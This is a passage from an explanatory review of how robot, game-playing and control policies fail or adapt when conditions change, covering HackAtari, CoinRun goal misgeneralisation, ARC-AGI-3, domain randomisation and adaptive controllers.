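The instruction also has some influence. In LIBERO-MOR, adding one irrelevant clause to a correct instruction reduced OpenVLA-OFT and another policy to less than 2% of their normal success. A policy that ignored the words would have performed as before, so the words evidently affect the movements, but they do not reliably determine the target. This is probably because many training scenes came with only one instruction, so a network could match the demonstrator from the image alone.

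### Taxi routes with forced detours

The same problem appears in systems without cameras or motors. For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) generated routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real Manhattan taxi rides, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next turn. This is behaviour cloning with directions such as "east" and "north" as the actions.

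The models proposed a legal turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route, but their performance broke down when Vafa and colleagues forced detours. The street map they reconstructed from the models' directions contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist.

A model can predict single turns accurately and still have such a bad map, because many different positions permit the same next move. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has 1,000 rows and continues until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. The researchers' stricter test compares whole sequences of later moves. Two routes should allow the same onward journeys if, and only if, they end at the same corner.

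*Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) reports the same weakness in a language model trained to navigate and identifies part of its cause. The test used 10,000 routes that the model had predicted correctly and forced it onto a different road at a critical step. The model then chose a passable road in only 11.85% of cases.

The training objective affects how well a model handles route changes. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reused the Manhattan data and replaced 75% of the model's choices with random legal turns. A transformer that also learned to predict its own next internal state completed more valid routes than one trained only to predict turns, and its implied map was more consistent. Learning from routes therefore does not by itself produce the incoherent map.

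A model may also have learned the streets but lose track of its position. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) describes a detour test that often forced the model to take the legal move to which it had assigned the lowest probability, as long as the destination could still be reached. Most failures coincided with a weak or noisy internal record of the current position, and the model gave up in only about 9% of failures. Correcting this record inside the network made illegal moves less likely, while random edits of the same size removed at most 9% of the probability on illegal moves. In this model, at least, detours mainly disrupted position tracking, and much of what it had learned about the streets was still usable.

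### How much do varied demonstrations help?

Fei and colleagues tried to reduce the robot failures by adding demonstrations from altered scenes to the training data. They replayed the original LIBERO action sequences in scenes with new cameras, lighting, textures, instructions, image noise or extra objects, and kept the runs that still succeeded. This produced more than 20,000 trajectories without new human demonstrations. Further training on them raised OpenVLA-OFT's overall success on LIBERO-Plus from 67.9% to 79.5%.

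| Change | Before | After | In the added training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 55.6% | 92.8% | yes |
| Image noise | 78.6% | 89.3% | yes |
| Object layout | 68.7% | 77.6% | extra objects only |
| Instruction wording | 81.0% | 85.8% | yes |
| Background | 91.0% | 93.9% | yes |
| Lighting | 92.7% | 94.9% | yes |
| Starting pose of the arm | 21.7% | 30.3% | no |

The largest gain was for changed camera viewpoints, but the training cameras were only 5 degrees away from the test cameras. The result shows that a policy can learn to handle viewpoints close to those in its training data, but it is little evidence about viewpoints further away. Success from new starting poses rose by 8.6 points even though the policy had not been trained on them, but about 70% of those attempts still failed. Replay cannot easily produce the missing training examples, because the old movements rarely fit a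 new starting pose or a moved target. Someone would have to record new movements, or a planning program would have to compute them.

Training on new scenes helps a policy generalise more than training on more recordings of a familiar scene. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues that trained policies on tasks people demonstrated with handheld grippers. Performance in new places and with new objects rose roughly as a power law in the number of places and objects in the training data. Beyond a certain point, extra demonstrations in the same places stopped helping.

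*Real2Worlds2Real* (2026) reports the same contrast for a simulated cup-stacking task. With the number of demonstrations fixed at 1,000, performance in 100 unseen scenes rose steadily as the number of training scenes increased from 10 to 1,000. Success rates levelled off when the number of demonstrations grew but the training scenes stayed the same.

Variety has diminishing returns too. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) compares 76 policies on two tasks, disposing of rubbish and fetching drinks. Each additional training object improved performance by less than the previous one, but also reduced the number of demonstrations needed per object.

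The kind of variety in the training data also matters. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) concludes that a range of tasks matters more than the number of demonstrations per task, and that varied scenes help more than varied skills when conditions change. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), which compares methods that improve robot policies with reward, found that practice in new scenes helped most in unseen scenes, and practice with new objects helped most with unseen objects. It also found that a small, narrow addition to the training data can make a policy less general. After practice with only one or four objects, even the better method did worse than the original policy on unseen objects, and it needed eight to do better.

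### Correction while the robot is working

Liu and colleagues leave the policy's weights alone and correct its movements as it generates them. Their method, Vision-Language Steering (VLS), works with diffusion policies and others that refine noise step by step:

1. A vision-language model reads the instruction and identifies the relevant objects, and other software locates key points on them in three dimensions.
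2. The vision-language model divides the task into stages and writes a short scoring program for each, which might reward a path that brings the gripper closer to the mug.
3. At every step of generation, the system nudges the candidate movements towards a higher score.
4. As the arm moves, the system strengthens or weakens the nudges and decides when to begin the next stage.

Steering raised the success rate of the fine-tuned π0.5 from 23.7% to 36.8% on moved objects and altered tasks in LIBERO-PRO. When objects moved, success rose from 16% to 45% in one group of tasks but only from 41% to 42% in another. Liu and colleagues argue that the policy already has the necessary motor skills but applies them in the wrong place. The improvement partly supports this, since the weights did not change, but the scoring programs also supplied spatial information that the policy had failed to extract itself.

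In further tests on a real arm, with 20 attempts per task, the unaided policy scored 0% and the steered policy 40% when an unfamiliar mug replaced a banana. Grasping the right object earned half marks, so the steered arm may have completed fewer than 40% of its attempts. Steering slows the robot because the system must generate and compare a batch of possible movements before each action. Larger batches gave better results in simulation but took longer to compute.

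## Do reward-trained game players cope with altered games?

Reinforcement learning avoids one weakness of copied policies, because the agent learns from its own attempts and so practises recovering from its own mistakes. However, it practises only in the game it trains on. An Atari agent typically sees hundreds of millions of frames from one game, with the same colours, rules and opponents throughout. It can reach a superhuman score without anyone knowing which features of the game it depends on.

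### Why make the games easier?

An agent may score lower on an altered game simply because the game is harder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) therefore tested agents mainly on simplified games. If people do as well or better after the change, difficulty cannot explain why an agent's score falls.

The HackAtari test suite changes games by overwriting values in the console's memory while they run, since their source code is not public. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, one variation stops all the cars. In Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo climbs to her joey, one removes the monkeys and coconuts that could kill her. Other variations change only a colour.

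The researchers tested ten kinds of agent on 17 games and probably 32 variations of those games. The paper's text gives 30 variations, but a caption and the appendix list both give 32. Six kinds of agent received the screen image, and four received information about the objects on it. All trained only on the original games, most for 200 million frames, and then played 30 episodes of each version.

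For comparison, people played 15 of the games between them, with one variation of each, and the final analysis included 128 players. Each person practised a single game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and the altered version for 15. Average scores rose in 13 games and fell in two, Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. Everyone played the altered version last, so extra practice may account for some of the improvement.

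### Pong with an opponent that stops moving

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. The computer's paddle follows the ball up and down, so an agent can learn to place its own paddle by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The two cues nearly always agree in training, so the agent earns little extra reward for tracking the ball itself.

The "lazy enemy" variation separates them. While the ball travels towards the agent, HackAtari keeps resetting the opponent's paddle to its previous height, so the paddle stands still until the agent hits the ball. The ball stays visible and behaves as before, so a player who watches it loses no useful information.

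The score in Pong is the difference in points when one side reaches 21. An agent trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, went from winning by 18 to losing by 15. People lost by 15 in the original and by 12 in the altered game. To compare such changes, Delfosse and colleagues subtract the score of random play:

$$\text{Change} = \frac{(M_{\text{mod}}-R_{\text{mod}})-(M_{\text{orig}}-R_{\text{orig}})}{|M_{\text{orig}}-R_{\text{orig}}|}$$

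$M$ is the player's average score and $R$ is the average score of random play, each measured in the modified or original game. At −100%, the player is no better than random. The formula gives about −85% for PPO and +55% for people, although people were far worse than PPO at the original game and only slightly better than PPO at the modified one.

A stationary paddle also makes the screen look unfamiliar, which could itself make a network play worse. But a network can clearly learn to play well from the ball alone, without the shortcut, though ordinary Pong does not require it to. In *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), PPO trained directly on the lazy-enemy version won by 18 points, while PPO trained on the original lost by 13.

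Importance maps, a standard tool for inspecting networks, would not have revealed the problem. They highlight the parts of an image that affect a network's output, and here they mark the ball and both paddles. Because they don't show how the network uses each object, an observer could easily conclude that the agent tracks the ball.

### Losses by type of agent

The 2025 study compared the agents' overall performance on a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional human games tester scores 1. Five of the six image-based agents lost between 1.0 and 1.4, and the sixth, IMPALA, lost 0.5. Three object-based agents lost 0.6 or 0.7, and a fourth, SCoBots, whose policy is a decision tree, lost 0.2. The table gives some of the game scores behind these averages, before and after each change.

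| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | SCoBots | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stops after its shot | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | 16 → 17 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 30 → 41 | 18 → 36 |
| Boxing: player's figure turns red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | 51 → 51 | −3 → −1 |
| Space Invaders: shields move three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 335 → 266 | 238 → 287 |
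| Frostbite: ice floes line up and stay still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,931 → 70 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 3,620 → 90 | 997 → 674 |

IMPALA stayed above the human reference score on average, but it lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games that people also played, and scored zero in four of them. Delfosse and colleagues suggest both that its training method may explain its advantage and that architecture matters more than the algorithm. Their experiments cannot separate the effects of training method and architecture. The paper describes PPO's network in two ways, one of which would make it similar to IMPALA's.

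Information about objects protects an agent from changes of colour, as the Boxing result shows, but much less from changes in how the game behaves. One neural network that received a list of objects went from winning at Pong by 19 points to losing by 20 when the opponent froze. SCoBots' small average loss is also partly due to its low starting scores. In Breakout, SCoBots scored 21 before and after a colour change, while PPO scored 391 before the change.

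Some of the zeros have another explanation. In Kangaroo, punching monkeys earns points, so removing the monkeys also removes a source of reward. When Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO from the start on the version without dangers, it still scored zero because it never found the remaining rewards. The change alone therefore does not explain its failure in that version. The Ms. Pac-Man results are better evidence of poor generalisation. In the same experiment, PPO scored 2,228 in a new maze when trained on that maze, but 456 when trained on the old one.

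Raw scores can also rise because the scoring has changed. When Obelix replaces Asterix as the character in the game Asterix, random play earns about nine times as many points. People's scores rose fifteenfold, but much of that increase may come from the new scoring.

*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, repeated the test on rebuilt versions of 15 Atari games. PPO agents scored lower under most changes, including simplifications and purely visual changes. The games run on new code, so the losses do not depend on HackAtari's way of editing memory. However, some variations alter the objective or the difficulty, and the main comparison covers only PPO.

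### Skilful play towards the wrong goal

An agent can also keep its skills in a new situation but use them for the wrong purpose. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) calls this goal misgeneralisation and demonstrates it with CoinRun, a platform game. The character starts at the left of each level and has to avoid obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward.

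During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Collecting coins and running right had earned the same reward in training, so the agent learned the wrong behaviour even though the reward was correct.

This differs from a loss of capability, in which the character dies or gets stuck. It also makes success rates hard to interpret, because many coins lie on the agent's route to the right. When the agent missed one, it kept going. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59% of levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.5%, and the small difference may only reflect the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

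"Goal" here describes what the behaviour achieves. The experiment does not show that the network represents the end of the level as something to reach, because a simple tendency to move rightwards past obstacles would produce the same results.

### A Go program and an unusual opponent

Practice against many strong opponents can leave weaknesses too. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, one of the best Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It drew KataGo into blunders, mainly failing to protect large circular groups of stones, which it then captured. Human experts could use the same method without a computer's help.

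KataGo learned by playing against itself, so it trained on a vast number of positions but few that would arise only against a different style of play. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences: training on positions built around the known attack, repeated training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers could still beat every defended version.

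### What does training on more levels change?

One objection to the Atari evidence is that the agents had little chance to learn anything general. Each practised one version of one game, whereas the people in the study already knew about roads, ladders and bouncing balls. People adapted better, but the study did not compare learners with the same experience. A fairer test of reinforcement learning would vary the game during training.

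Generated levels were an early way to test whether agents cope with altered games. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun for this purpose and reported that existing algorithms could learn to play nearly all its levels well, given enough training levels and time. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) extended the approach to the 16 games of Procgen in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. Agents overfitted to small sets of levels in almost every game, and some games required as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between training and test scores.

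Those results concern new levels from the same generator. The agent in the 2023 CoinRun paper trained on 100,000 levels and still ran past the coin, because the coin's position relative to the end was the same in all of them. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading coins over just the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere in a level. Di Langosco and colleagues found that the error became rarer as more training levels had randomly placed coins. The number of levels matters less here than whether some of them distinguish reaching the coin from running to the end.

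Such levels may be rare in a training set. Suppose that only one level in 1,000 has a coin away from the end. An agent that always runs right then loses at most 0.1% of the average reward, so training has little incentive to correct it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes an objective based on regret, the difference between the best possible return in a context $c$ and the policy's own return:

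$$\text{Regret}(\pi,c)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',c)-J(\pi,c)$$

Minimax training searches for the policy with the lowest worst-case expected regret. In the example, running right earns an almost perfect average reward but has high regret on the rare level, so training concentrates on that level. The paper proves that approximately maximising average reward can produce goal misgeneralisation, while approximately minimising the worst regret cannot.

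The experiments in generated grid worlds partly support the proposal. Ordinary training on randomised levels still produced policies with the wrong goal. Existing methods that choose levels by estimated regret were more robust, but they did not always find the policy that the theory describes. The approach also depends on a generator that can produce informative levels, such as ones that put the coin in different places.

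### General models in unfamiliar games

Large pretrained models learn from far broader data than an agent trained on one game, and some now do well in games that are new to them. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, presents turn-based puzzle games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by acting. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones in harder puzzles. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the model's prompt includes "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

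The score depends on both progress and efficiency. Under the rule that *Schema* (2026) describes, level $l$ of a game with $L$ levels has the weight $w_l = 2l/(L(L+1))$, so later levels count for more and the weights add up to 1. The agent's efficiency on that level is $e_l = (h_l/a_l)^2$, up to a maximum of 1.15, where $h_l$ is the number of actions in the human baseline and $a_l$ the number the agent used. An agent that completes the first $k$ levels scores

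$$\min\Big(\sum_{l \le k} w_l,\; \sum_{l \le k} w_l\, e_l\Big)$$

The first sum caps the score, so fast play on some levels cannot make up for unfinished ones. An agent that completes the first four levels of a six-level game at the human pace scores 10/21, or 48%. If it needs twice as many actions, it scores 12%. The benchmark score is the average score across games, not the percentage of games won.

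In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games, which the organisers do not release for general use. The model used the standard harness, the software that connects every model to the games in the same way. Between moves, the model can keep only the visible notes it chooses to carry forward. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% with the same harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

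Astra reached 99.9% with a second harness, which also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. It still scored 96.7% with this harness when its reasoning effort was set to "none". Much of the difficulty on the standard harness therefore seems to be keeping track of what the model has already worked out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model got past the first level on the official harness, but Sol completed all six levels when it could retain its reasoning.

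On the second harness at its highest reasoning setting, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline is the median number of actions taken by people who completed the level, in a test of about 500 members of the public. Astra's notes recorded objects, coordinates and rules in a compact shorthand, so part of what it had learned about a game was written down.

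Results on the benchmark's 25 public games are weaker evidence, because newer models may have seen those games in training, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) points out. Some of the games' difficulty also seems to be visual or spatial. In *DiG-bench* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of five text games modelled on public ARC-AGI-3 games, although the text versions could not reproduce the original logic exactly.

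Astra's score does not contradict the Atari results, because the two tests differ in almost every respect.

| | HackAtari | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Player | a policy trained on one game | a general pretrained model |
| What is unfamiliar | one feature of a familiar game | the rules and aim of a new game |
| Memory during play | usually the last four frames | notes or reasoning from earlier in the game |
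| Pace | continuous action | turns, with time to reason |
| Measure | points, compared with the original game | levels completed and actions used |

An ARC-AGI-3 player expects to learn new rules and has several levels in which to use them. A HackAtari agent has strong habits from the original game, and what happens on the screen is its only signal that they no longer apply. Most of these agents also cannot remember a failed attempt. Astra's weights stay fixed during a game, but it can change its strategy when a prediction fails. ARC-AGI-3's games have deterministic rules and definite endings, so ARC Prize does not treat the result as evidence about open-ended situations.

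Testing general models on the altered Atari games would be a more direct comparison. Delfosse and colleagues suggest doing this with JAXtari, either by letting a model play from the screen or by having it write a program that plays the games. They have not yet reported results for either.

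## What happens when physical parameters change, and what helps?

A policy can fail in a scene that looks exactly as it did in training because a motor has become stronger or a load heavier. A system whose state is a single number is enough to show this. Let $x$ be the distance from a target, $u$ the push that the policy applies, and $b$ the strength of the motor:

$$x' = x + b\,u, \qquad u = -k\,x$$

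Here $x'$ is the distance after the push, and $k$ is the gain that the policy has learned. Combining the two equations gives $x' = (1-bk)\,x$, so each step multiplies the error by $1-bk$. If $b = 1$ in training, the best gain is $k = 1$, which reaches the target in one step. At $b = 2$, the same policy jumps from one side of the target to the other forever, and at $b = 2.5$, each overshoot is 1.5 times as large as the last.

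| Motor strength $b$ | Error multiplier with $k = 1$ | Error multiplier with $k = 2/3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.33 |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | −0.67 |
| 3 | −2 | −1 |

If $b$ can lie anywhere from 0.5 to 2.5, the best fixed choice is $k = 2/3$, which shrinks the error by at least a third at every step. But when $b = 1$, this choice leaves a third of the error after each step, while $k = 1$ would leave none. An agent that estimates $b$ from its first move can avoid this drawback by setting $k = 1/b$ from then on.

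### Randomising the parameters in training

The usual remedy in robotics is domain randomisation. The designer draws new parameters for every training attempt, and the policy maximises its average return over the draws:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p}\big[J(\pi,c)\big]$$

Suppose the score is the squared error after one step. The best gain is then $k = \mathbb{E}[b]/\mathbb{E}[b^2]$, which is about 0.58 when $b$ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.5. This policy works across the whole range. But rare cases count for little in an average, as in the coin example. If $b$ is 1 in 99% of attempts and 2.5 in the other 1%, the best gain is $k \approx 0.96$, and the error at $b = 2.5$ grows by 41% a step. In longer attempts the growing error would eventually dominate the average, unless every failed attempt simply scores zero.

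Tobin, Fong and colleagues popularised the method in 2017 by randomising visual appearance. They trained a network on simulated images with random textures and lighting, and it then located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. Researchers can randomise friction, mass or motor strength in the same way, but they need a simulator in which these can vary, or several physical robots.

Chapman and colleagues avoid the need for many training contexts by using the equations of motion. Their method, context sample enhancement, records a step in the one available context $c_0$ and calculates what would have happened in a nearby context $c$:

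$$s'_c \approx s'_{c_0} + \frac{\partial s'}{\partial c}\,(c - c_0)$$

It corrects the reward in the same way, and the policy trains on the altered records. In the gain example, a push of −0.5 from $x = 1$ gives $x = 0.5$ when $b = 1$. The derivative with respect to $b$ is the push itself, so the estimate for $b = 1.4$ is $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$, which is exact. Changes in mass are harder to correct for because acceleration is proportional to $1/m$. Starting from $m = 1$, the straight-line estimate of $1/m$ at $m = 1.1$ is 0.9, close to the true 0.909. At $m = 2$ the estimate is zero, which would mean that no force could accelerate the object.

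Chapman and colleagues prove that the resulting error in predicted return grows with the square of the distance from $c_0$, and they confirm this in a small grid world. The proof requires smooth dynamics and a discount factor low enough to offset how much the system amplifies differences. For the gain example with $k = 1$, the discount factor would have to be below 0.5, so a reward ten steps away would count for less than 0.1% of an immediate one. The method also assumes that the agent can observe the context and its derivatives.

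When there is only one training context, every other context counts as extrapolation from the recorded data. On a simulated pendulum with altered gravity, context sample enhancement and randomisation around the training context both consistently outperformed ordinary training. In some contexts, context sample enhancement did much better than randomisation, even though randomisation had access to the true dynamics near the training context. When the context was a simulated cheetah's target speed, both methods kept nearly their full performance between 0 and 2, but ordinary training did best above 2.6.

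### Optimising for the worst case

A designer who cares about rare failures can replace the average with a minimum:

$$\max_\pi\; \min_{c \in C}\; J(\pi,c)$$

The inner minimum picks the context in the set $C$ where the policy does worst, and the outer maximum looks for the policy whose worst result is best. If the return in the gain example is minus the size of the error after one step, this gives

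$$k = \frac{2}{b_{\min}+b_{\max}}$$

which is the 2/3 of the example. How often $b$ takes each value no longer matters.

The result depends on the choice of $C$. If a cautious designer allows for any $b$ from 0.1 to 10, the gain falls to about 0.2, and at $b = 1$ the policy needs 21 steps to reduce the error to 1% of its starting value, compared with 5 steps at $k = 2/3$. A set that is too narrow does not guarantee stability outside it. With $k = 2/3$, the system still settles at $b = 2.8$, which is beyond the design range, but it oscillates for ever at $b = 3$ and diverges above that.

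The objective can also become useless if no policy can reduce the error in one of the contexts. If $C$ includes a dead motor, $b = 0$, the error there stays the same whatever the policy does. Gains of 0.01 and 2/3 then have equally good worst cases, so the objective does not favour the useful gain of 2/3. Minimising regret, as in the coin-collecting experiments, avoids this problem because no policy could have done better with a dead motor, so the regret there is zero. For neural networks, the training algorithm also has to search for the worst context again each time the policy changes.

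### Identifying the parameters while acting

A fixed gain has to serve every motor at once. An agent with memory can estimate the motor's strength from what its last push achieved:

$$\hat b = \frac{x' - x}{u}$$

Suppose $x = 3$ and $b = 2.5$, and the agent starts with the cautious $k = 2/3$. It pushes by −2, which moves it by −5 to −2. Dividing the movement by the push gives $\hat b = 2.5$, so the agent sets $k = 0.4$ and reaches the target on its second move.

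The first move has to be safe before the agent knows anything, and large enough to be informative. If the position reading is off by 0.2, a push of 2 gives an estimate of $b$ that is off by 0.1, while a push of 0.1 gives one that is off by 2. Overestimating $b$ only slows the agent down, but an estimate below half the true value makes the system diverge.

Kumar, Fu and colleagues applied this idea to a walking robot in *RMA* (rapid motor adaptation, 2021). In simulation, the policy received a compressed description of the true friction, load and motor strength. A second network then learned to estimate that description from about half a second of the robot's recent states and commands. On the real robot, the policy used this estimate instead, and the weights of both networks stayed fixed.

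Updating the weights by training under the new conditions is slower and may not help. Jeen tested this with policies pretrained on recorded data and found that none of the methods consistently improved on its starting performance after 250,000 further steps of practice.

An agent that knows the parameter can still respond to it wrongly. In the gain example, the designer knows that $k = 1/b$ for every motor, but a network has to learn this relationship from examples. Suppose the network always receives the exact value of $b$, trains at $b = 0.5$ and $b = 1.5$, and fits a straight line through the two correct gains. At $b = 1$ the line gives $k = 4/3$, which still removes two thirds of the error in a step. At $b = 2$ it gives zero, so the agent does nothing, and at $b = 2.5$ the gain is negative, so the agent pushes away from the target.

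### Hidden dynamics inside a world model

Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, tested how far a learned response to inferred physics extends. They built on DreamerV3, a system that learns a world model and trains its policy on rollouts imagined by that model. An added encoder compresses recent observations and actions into a short list of numbers, $z_t$. It trains together with a predictor $f$ to minimise

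$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|o_{t+1} - f(o_t,a_t,z_t)\big\|^2$$

where $o$ is an observation and $a$ an action. If the same push can move a weak motor a little and a strong one a lot, the current position and push are not enough to predict the next position. The list $z_t$ therefore has to carry information about the motor. No one tells the encoder the true gravity or strength.

One task was to swing a ball on a string into a cup, and another was to make a simulated figure walk. Gravity ranged from 4.9 to 14.7 in training (9.81 is normal), and from 0.98 to 4.9 or 14.7 to 19.6 in the extrapolation tests. The string was 0.15 to 0.45 long in training, and 0.03 to 0.15 or 0.45 to 0.6 in the tests. The walker's motor strength was 0.5 to 1.5 times normal in training, and 0.1 to 0.5 or 1.5 to 2.0 times normal in the tests. The table shows scores on a scale up to 1, averaged over the middle half of the results.

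| Task and input | Interpolation, all methods | Extrapolation: randomised training only | Extrapolation: true parameters supplied | Extrapolation: parameters inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in cup, state readings | 0.92–0.95 | 0.20 | 0.23–0.28 | 0.37 |
| Ball in cup, camera | 0.92–0.95 | 0.14 | 0.19–0.24 | 0.27 |
| Walker, state readings | 0.94–0.97 | 0.75 | 0.70–0.75 | 0.78 |

Within the training range, randomisation alone did nearly as well as any other method. Outside it, inference helped, but the paper's largest gain, 96% over randomisation, is the rise from 0.14 to 0.27 in the second row, which is still less than a third of the interpolation score. The walker's score fell much less, which Röder and colleagues attribute to test strengths closer to the training range. A string a tenth of its normal length may also make the ball task harder for any policy, so some of the drop there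 may not be a failure to generalise.

Röder and colleagues suggest that inferred parameters worked better than true ones because a network given the exact values overfits to those it saw in training. But when the walker used a camera, supplying the true parameters worked slightly better, scoring 0.78 against 0.76 for inferring them. The inferred scores also come from two versions of the method, one of which did better on the ball task and the other on the walker, so a user would not know in advance which to choose.

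When one parameter was inside the training range and the other outside, scores fell in between. On the ball task with state readings, inference scored 0.68 and randomisation about 0.45. With a camera, a method that received the true values again scored best, at 0.63 compared with 0.60.

Röder and colleagues also prove that a short window of experience can contain nearly all the available information about the context. At a rate of forgetting typical of these simulators, about 64 steps of a 1,000-step episode are enough. The proof assumes that the policy explores enough for different contexts to produce distinguishable movements, because a tiny push, for example, reveals little about $b$. The proof covers how much information $z_t$ contains and doesn't show whether the policy will use it well.

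### Parameters that jump

Every remedy so far depends on similar physical systems needing similar actions. Wiring a motor backwards changes $b$ from 1 to −1, as with the trackpad that scrolls the wrong way. The multiplier is then $1-k$ for one wiring and $1+k$ for the other, and no fixed gain $k$ brings both below 1 in absolute value. The worst case is smallest at $k = 0$, which means not moving.

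Benad and colleagues built simulated tasks that include such changes, such as reversed motors and swapped control channels. Each agent trained on 20 contexts. The table shows average scores on a scale from 0 to 1, separating tasks where one policy can work in all contexts from tasks where no single policy can.

| Method | One policy can serve all | One policy cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised training | 0.71 | 0.41 |
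| True context added to the input | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| General agent with memory | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Context inferred, then used to generate weights | 0.76 | 0.80 |

These averages combine the training contexts with the interpolation and extrapolation tests, so they do not measure extrapolation separately. On held-out contexts, Benad and colleagues report an average advantage of 58% over randomisation and 11.5% over adding the true context to the input. A motor's direction has only two possible values, so extrapolation in those tasks presumably involved the accompanying continuous factor, such as mass or arm length.

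The gain example shows why generating weights from the context, as the last method does, might help. The correct push is $-x/b$, the product of the state $x$ and a factor that depends on the context. A network that receives $b$ as an extra input first takes weighted sums of its inputs, so it has to approximate this product in later layers. If a second network outputs $-1/b$ as a weight, the policy can multiply it by $x$ directly, and the second network can reverse the weight's sign when the wiring changes.

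However, the agent with memory also did far better than randomisation on the incompatible tasks, without any special treatment of the context. Much of the improvement may therefore come just from detecting which case applies. That agent had many more parameters than the others, so the comparison is not exact. On one walking task, randomisation alone was enough, and supplying or inferring the context sometimes worsened performance.

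The new method's reliance on a learned dynamics model is also a weakness. Benad and colleagues warn that errors in that model can spread to the policy, particularly if the physics keeps changing during an attempt.

### An adaptive controller around a copied policy

The experiments above trained policies on reward, usually in simulators with adjustable physics. A cloned policy is often trained only on recordings from one set of conditions. If the dynamics later differ, an engineer can add a controller that tries to cancel the difference, instead of making the policy stop.

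Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, combine two existing methods to do this. Taylor Series Imitation Learning trains the policy to match the expert's commands and also how those commands change with the state. The second method, an adaptive controller, needs no training and runs alongside the policy:

1. A predictor uses the known model to calculate where the system should be.
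2. The controller compares the prediction with the measured state and attributes the difference to an unknown force.
3. A filter removes rapid fluctuations from the estimated force.
4. The controller subtracts the filtered estimate from the policy's command.

In the gain example with $b = 1$ and $k = 1$, a steady wind of 0.3 would leave the system permanently 0.3 away from its target. A controller that has measured the wind removes this offset by adding a push of −0.3.

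Gahlawat and colleagues derive a bound on the average distance between the true system's state $X_t$ and the expert's state $x_t^*$:

$$\max_t\, \mathbb{E}\,\|X_t - x_t^*\| \;\le\; \rho_{\text{imitation}} + \rho_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The imitation term shrinks roughly as $\log n / n$ with the number of demonstrations $n$, but more demonstrations do not reduce the uncertainty term. The bound rests on several assumptions:

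- The effect of a command on the system is known exactly.
- The unknown forces and noise grow no faster with the state than known limits allow.
- Under the expert's control, any two runs of the known system approach each other exponentially, at a known rate.
- The expert and learned policies are smooth, with known limits on how sharply they vary.
- The learned model of the system is accurate on the expert's trajectories.

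The first assumption excludes the change in motor strength described at the start of this section. An error in $b$ produces a discrepancy that depends on the command, including the controller's own correction, but the theory allows only for discrepancies that depend on time and state. A simplified controller without a filter can become unstable as a result. Suppose it uses $b = 1$ when the true value is 1.5. The plain policy with $k = 1$ would still converge, halving its error at each step. With the correction added, the distance swings from 1 to −0.5, 1, −1.25 and 1.75, and keeps growing in size. The full method includes a filter partly to prevent such reactions, but the published guarantee does not cover this case.

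The requirement that runs approach each other also excludes an expert who passes an obstacle on the left from one starting point and on the right from another, because those runs have to separate. Matching how the expert's commands change with the state requires derivatives of the expert's policy, which are available when the expert is a program but not when a person guides the arm.

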